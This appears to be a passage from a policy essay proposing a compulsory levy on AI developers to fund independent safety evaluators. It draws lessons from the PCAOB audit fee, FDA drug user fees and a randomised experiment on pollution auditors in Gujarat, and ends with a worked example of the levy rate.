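The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for themselves or their customers). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, must approve the PCAOB's budget and fee every year.

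The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) and the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out how this works:

1. In March the PCAOB describes its plans for the following year to the SEC, which replies with guidance on the budget.
2. The PCAOB sends a preliminary budget. SEC staff examine it and return their comments in a "passback" letter.
3. The PCAOB's board adopts a final budget in an open meeting, and the SEC approves it if the costs are ones that the fee may lawfully cover.
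4. The PCAOB subtracts its other income, mainly registration and annual fees from audit firms, and divides the rest between companies and broker-dealers.
5. Each listed company worth more than $75 million on average over the previous year receives a bill. Its share of the total equals its share of the market value of all the companies that pay. Investment funds pay only above $500 million, and only a tenth of their value counts.
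6. A company that has not paid after 30 days owes interest at 6% a year. Its auditor may not sign a clean opinion on its accounts until it pays, with a few exceptions.

The 2026 fee totaled $306.0 million, according to the SEC (2026), and listed companies owed $280.3 million of it. A company that made up 1% of the market would owe about $2.8 million. If every company's stock doubled in value, nobody's bill would change, because the PCAOB's budget determines how much it collects and share prices only determine how companies divide the cost. The assessment fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose would lack this protection.

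The fee pays for the PCAOB, not for audits. Each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so auditors still have a reason to please their clients, and the PCAOB tries to catch the ones who do. A similar fee on AI developers could fund the public office that licenses and checks private verifiers, but developers could still choose the verifiers they liked best.

The law also lets the PCAOB pay well. SEC commissioner Caroline Crenshaw points out in *Statement In Support Of The PCAOB's 2025 Budget* that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ties PCAOB salaries to pay in comparable private jobs rather than government pay. CAISI cannot match METR's pay, so a similar rule could matter more to it than a modest budget increase. Crenshaw also compared the PCAOB's budget of roughly $399 million with American capital markets worth about $120 trillion. That is about a third of a cent for every $1,000 of investments.

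### Attempts to abolish and shrink the PCAOB

In May 2025 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a budget bill that would have transferred the PCAOB's duties to the SEC within a year and stopped the SEC from collecting the fee. Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into ‘Byrd Rule’ Wall in Senate*, reports that the SEC had set aside as much as $100 million to do the work, a quarter of what the PCAOB was spending. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the plan fell under a rule that keeps non-budget matters out of such bills. Keeping the plan in the bill would have required 60 votes instead of a simple majority, and its supporters did not have 60.

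Opponents of the PCAOB's spending could still limit it through the SEC, which controls its budget. In January the SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and the fee fell by 18.4%. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" on the companies that pay it. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* lists a planned reduction in staff from 864 to 817 and a 52% pay cut for the chair.

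Eight days after approving the budget, the SEC named a new chair and three other members to the PCAOB's board, leaving only one member from the previous board (SEC, 2026). One of the new members was an associate director of the White House budget office. In March the SEC advertised for managers of a new group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that this group might take over the PCAOB's enforcement work, though the SEC had not said so. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August the PCAOB planned to close the office that represents investors.

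The collected fee is still subject to some government budget rules. The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, which had to hold back 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million. But the $22.8 million held back the previous year became available again. The government shutdown of autumn 2025 also delayed the SEC's comments on the budget.

Still, the PCAOB had $362 million in a year when its overseers thought it too expensive, far more than the roughly $10 million CAISI had in a year when both parties thought it needed more. A compulsory fee gave the PCAOB a large and fairly steady income but did not protect the people who decided how to spend it.

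### How drug companies pay for drug reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve new medicines before companies can sell them in the United States. In 1992, companies were waiting a long time for its decisions, so Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Under the act, companies pay fees that let the FDA employ more reviewers. In return, the FDA agrees to performance goals, such as deadlines for its decisions.

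The law lasts five years at a time, and Congress has renewed it six times, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) by BIO, a biotechnology trade group. The current version ends on 30 September 2027. Work on the next one began with a public meeting in July 2025. The FDA and the industry then negotiated the fees and goals, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain, and in August 2026 the FDA published a proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032. The public had until 16 October to comment, and Congress must now turn the agreement into law or the fees will stop. The process takes more than two years, which is longer than many AI models remain among the most advanced.

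In the 2016 fiscal year, fees supplied 65% of the FDA's budget for its human drugs programme and 42% of the whole agency's budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2017).

Congress worried from the start that it, or a later Congress, might use the fees as an excuse to cut the FDA's public money. The law therefore contains a "trigger" that lets the FDA collect and use the fees only if public spending on the same work stays at or above a minimum that rises with inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2017). In 2016 the minimum for drug reviews was $221.9 million, and the FDA committed $320.9 million of public money, 45% more than required.

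A trigger could protect CAISI in the same way. If Congress created a levy on AI developers, it could let CAISI collect the money only while its public budget stayed at $10 million or more in 2026 prices. But CAISI could then lose both kinds of income at once in a budget dispute. A milder rule could reduce the levy in proportion to any shortfall in public money, so that a 10% shortfall would reduce the levy by only 10%.

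### What the drug fees bought

Congress's investigative agency, the GAO, reviewed the first decade of drug fees. Its *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) found that the fees had increased funding and shortened approval times for drugs, as Congress intended, though times for biological products such as vaccines fluctuated.

They also had drawbacks. The FDA had a smaller share of its money left for other activities. Reviewers had heavier workloads and less training, and more of them left. The rate at which companies withdrew drugs for safety reasons had also recently risen. Faster reviews may have let more dangerous drugs through, but the rise alone does not show this, because the number and type of new drugs also changed. This evidence is more than 20 years old, so it is more useful for understanding how such a bargain can go wrong than how the FDA works today.

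Critics of the arrangement fear "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The minutes of a finance meeting on 24 March 2026 list eight FDA officials and seven industry representatives, some of them from drug companies such as Bayer and Vertex, but nobody from a patient or consumer group (FDA, 2026). Consumer groups had a separate series of meetings with officials. At the sixth, on 20 April, officials gave an overview of the proposed agreement, and the groups raised concerns about public health and about independent researchers' access to data (FDA, 2026).

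This problem would be worse for an AI evaluator that depended on developers' fees if the developers could negotiate its goals. They would almost certainly ask for speed, because a delayed launch helps a rival. Evaluators already have very little time, and a levy with deadlines could fund more of them but still leave each one too rushed to find much. The drug industry's next agreement with the FDA may relax its deadlines a little by letting the agency extend a decision date once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

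### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a study of factory pollution in India. In the state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new kind of audit, while the other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

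The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors, so no factory could reward or punish them.
- Every audit earned the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of doing the measurements properly.
- Independent engineers measured some of the same chimneys and pipes again soon after the auditors had left. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more.

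Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly only under the new one, so the old reports were wrong because of the auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill.

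The factories with the new audits also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with how widely pollution varied between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

The experiment tested all four changes as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A government that copied only the central pool and left out the re-checks might get a much smaller effect.

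### What carries over to AI

AI evaluators, like the Gujarat auditors, are tempted to please whoever hires them, although there is less sign that they fabricate results. Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. A fund or government office could collect money from developers and pay evaluators a fee that it sets in advance.

Re-checks could also work if a second team repeated a random fifth of the judgements within each audit, using the same records. With perhaps six large developers, there would be too few audits to repeat many of them in full, and a second AAL-2 audit would cost another $1 million or more. If the first team had softened ten findings, the second team would have about an 89% chance of checking at least one of them. The second team would need access to the same confidential material, and the developer would have to keep the tested version of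 the model. Judging whether a model was being deceptive is also less clear-cut than measuring the dust from a chimney, so two honest teams may disagree.

Random assignment is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had enough auditors to draw from, and almost any of them could measure a factory's smoke. Only a few hundred people assess frontier AI, and they specialise. If three organisations could review a developer's model for biological risks, but one had recently worked for the developer and another was busy, only one would be left. A fund could still take the choice away from the developer by picking the evaluator itself. It could start to draw lots once each subject had five or six qualified organisations.

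The pollution regulator in Gujarat could also punish factories that broke the limit, and the audits reduced pollution because factories knew this. Better reports on AI would change less in a country where no official can act on them. Developers would also have to open their most secret systems to an evaluator they had not chosen, and are unlikely to agree unless a law requires it.

| Model | Who pays | What sets the amount | Who picks the assessor | What could end the money |
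|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and four donors | What each chooses to give | The fund, now run by the developers' industry body | Contributors give no more |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | Leading AI companies | 0.05% of AI capital spending | An independent fund | A company leaves, or capital spending falls |
| PCAOB | Listed companies and broker-dealers | A yearly budget that the SEC approves | Each company picks its auditor; the PCAOB inspects the auditors | Congress ends the fee, or the SEC cuts the budget |
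| FDA drug reviews | Drug companies and taxpayers | Talks between the FDA and the industry every five years | The FDA uses its own staff | Congress fails to renew the law, or cuts public money below the trigger |
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | A fixed fee for each audit | Random draw | The experiment ends |

### The case for guaranteed money

Safety testing benefits people who do not pay for it, so those who do pay buy too little. Suppose a new test for biological risks would cost $4 million to create and be worth $1.5 million to each of five developers. Its total value to them would be $7.5 million, but no developer would fund it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A levy of $0.8 million on each would cover the cost and leave each developer $0.7 million better off, and the public would be safer as well. Developers could achieve the same result by agreement, but in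 practice their agreement has produced a pool of a little over $10 million after three years.

Another reason to guarantee funding is to keep evaluators independent. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Donations already make METR less dependent on those companies, but donors can stop giving. If a public body sets the amount and another body spends it, an evaluator can publish a harsh report without losing next year's income.

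Guaranteed money would also help evaluators hire and keep staff. An evaluator with a two-year grant cannot honestly promise anyone a five-year job, and students choosing a subject or accountants considering whether to retrain look further ahead than two years. Evaluators could also commit to secure laboratories and computing contracts for longer periods, which makes them cheaper. A government can give some of this certainty without a levy, as Britain does with its four-year plan for AISI.

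Building an institution before it is needed also costs less. Brundage and colleagues observe that in cars, aircraft and food, strict outside inspection often began only after major disasters. Evaluators cannot hire and train a large staff in the weeks after an accident. If the money arrives only then, much of it will go on higher pay for the few people who already do the work.

### Objections and replies

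The drug fees make capture the most obvious worry, because an agency that gets 65% of a programme's budget from an industry may hesitate to upset that industry. The danger is greatest when the payers help set the agency's goals, which a levy need not allow. Listed companies pay the PCAOB according to a formula and cannot demand faster inspections in exchange. A levy on AI developers could follow the same rule, with public minutes and no role for developers in choosing evaluators. Developers would keep some influence under either a levy or general taxation, because they know far more about their models than officials do and will always be the main people to ask.

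Political control is harder to guard against, as the recent history of both the PCAOB and CAISI shows. Fixed terms for board members, a common remedy, did not prevent the change at the PCAOB. It would help to split the money among several evaluators, some of them outside government, and to give each a legal right to publish. If a president silenced one, the others could still report. Non-profits with private donors would be a valuable further check, so a levy should add to donations instead of replacing them.

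Evaluators with a guaranteed income might also become complacent and run the same tests every year while the models changed. Brundage and colleagues list complacency among the most urgent risks for AI auditing. A government can guarantee the total funding without guaranteeing any organisation's share. Evaluators could compete for contracts of three to five years, and the fund could refuse to renew a contract if re-checks found careless work. This would bring back some insecurity, but evaluators would lose income for doing poor work rather than for displeasing a developer.

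A levy's cost to small developers depends on the company size at which it starts to apply. The PCAOB's fee and the Illinois audit law both exempt smaller companies, and a new company would pay nothing under a levy with a similar threshold. A compulsory audit is a bigger burden than a levy because it takes staff time as well as money, and a large developer might welcome rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. A levy could reduce this problem if the common fund paid for smaller companies' audits.

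Some people who favour testing would still wait, because the science is young. A law that required particular tests in 2027 could force companies to spend money on tests that meant nothing by 2029. This is a good reason not to write tests into law, but a much weaker reason not to fund testing, because a law can fix who pays and how much while evaluators revise the tests every few months. The science being unfinished is also a reason to spend money on better methods. Whoever distributes the money might favour the methods they already know, as donors may do now, so reserving part of the fund for untried approaches would help.

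The shortage of qualified people is a reason to start with a small levy. If a government gave evaluators $500 million next year, they would mostly compete with one another for the same few hundred specialists. A levy that began at $50 million and rose on a published schedule would give people time and a reason to train.

### A worked levy

A levy's rate is the budget it funds divided by the revenue it applies to. The budget below is for one country and uses 2025 and 2026 prices.

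| Purpose | Yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A public evaluator | $100 million | Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI will eventually need |
| Outside audits of ten developers | $30 million | $3 million each, well above the minimum for a moderate audit |
| Two laboratory trials in biology | $4 million | The first trial cost $1.9 million |
| Training assessors and developing new methods | $16 million | An assumption |
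| Total | $150 million | |

Suppose that ten large developers have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year from AI, a reasonable assumption given that Anthropic alone had $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. To raise $150 million, the rate would have to be 0.15%, or $1.50 for every $1,000 of revenue. If developers passed all of it on, a customer who paid $20 a month for a chatbot would pay 36 cents more a year. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would have about $44 billion in annual revenue and owe $66 million, a third of what it expects to invest each year in its arrangement with Accenture.

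Congress could exempt the first $500 million of each developer's revenue. The ten developers would then pay on a combined $95 billion, and the rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.158%. A developer with $600 million in revenue would owe about $158,000 instead of $900,000, while Anthropic's bill would go up by less than $3 million.

The rate should change every year to raise the same budget, as the fee for registering securities with the SEC does. For the year from October 2026, the SEC's target for that fee rose with inflation to $919 million. According to Mayer Brown's *SEC Filing Fees Are Decreasing To $87.00 Per Million Dollars!* (2026), the SEC cut the rate from $138.10 to $87.00 per million dollars, which implies that it expected companies to register far more securities. An AI levy that worked this way would not rise and fall with the market:

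| Developers' combined revenue | Rate that raises $150 million | Amount that a fixed rate of 0.15% would raise |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion, after a slump | 0.25% | $90 million |
| $100 billion | 0.15% | $150 million |
| $200 billion, after a boom | 0.075% | $300 million |

With a fixed rate, evaluators would have to cut their work by 40% in the slump and would receive more than they could sensibly spend in the boom. If the rate adjusted, developers would pay the same total throughout, though it would be a larger share of their revenue in the slump.

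An AI levy would be more vulnerable than the PCAOB's fee to the loss of a single payer. Thousands of companies pay the PCAOB, so one bankruptcy would barely affect its funding. If Anthropic provided 44% of the levy and then collapsed, the other developers' bills would have to rise by almost 80% to replace its share, and they would probably ask Congress to cut the budget instead. A reserve would give everyone time to adjust. Setting the levy at 0.18% instead of 0.15% would raise an extra $30 million a year, enough to build a reserve equal to a full year's budget in five years.

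Revenue is also an imperfect measure. Google puts its models into its search engine and Meta into its social networks, and neither charges most users for them, so it is hard to say how much of their income comes from AI. Lawmakers could instead charge developers according to the computing they use for training, which is closer to the source of the danger, but outsiders would find it harder to verify than revenue, which accountants already check. A simple compromise would be to divide half the budget by AI revenue and half by spending on computing, so that a company could not escape the levy by giving its models away.
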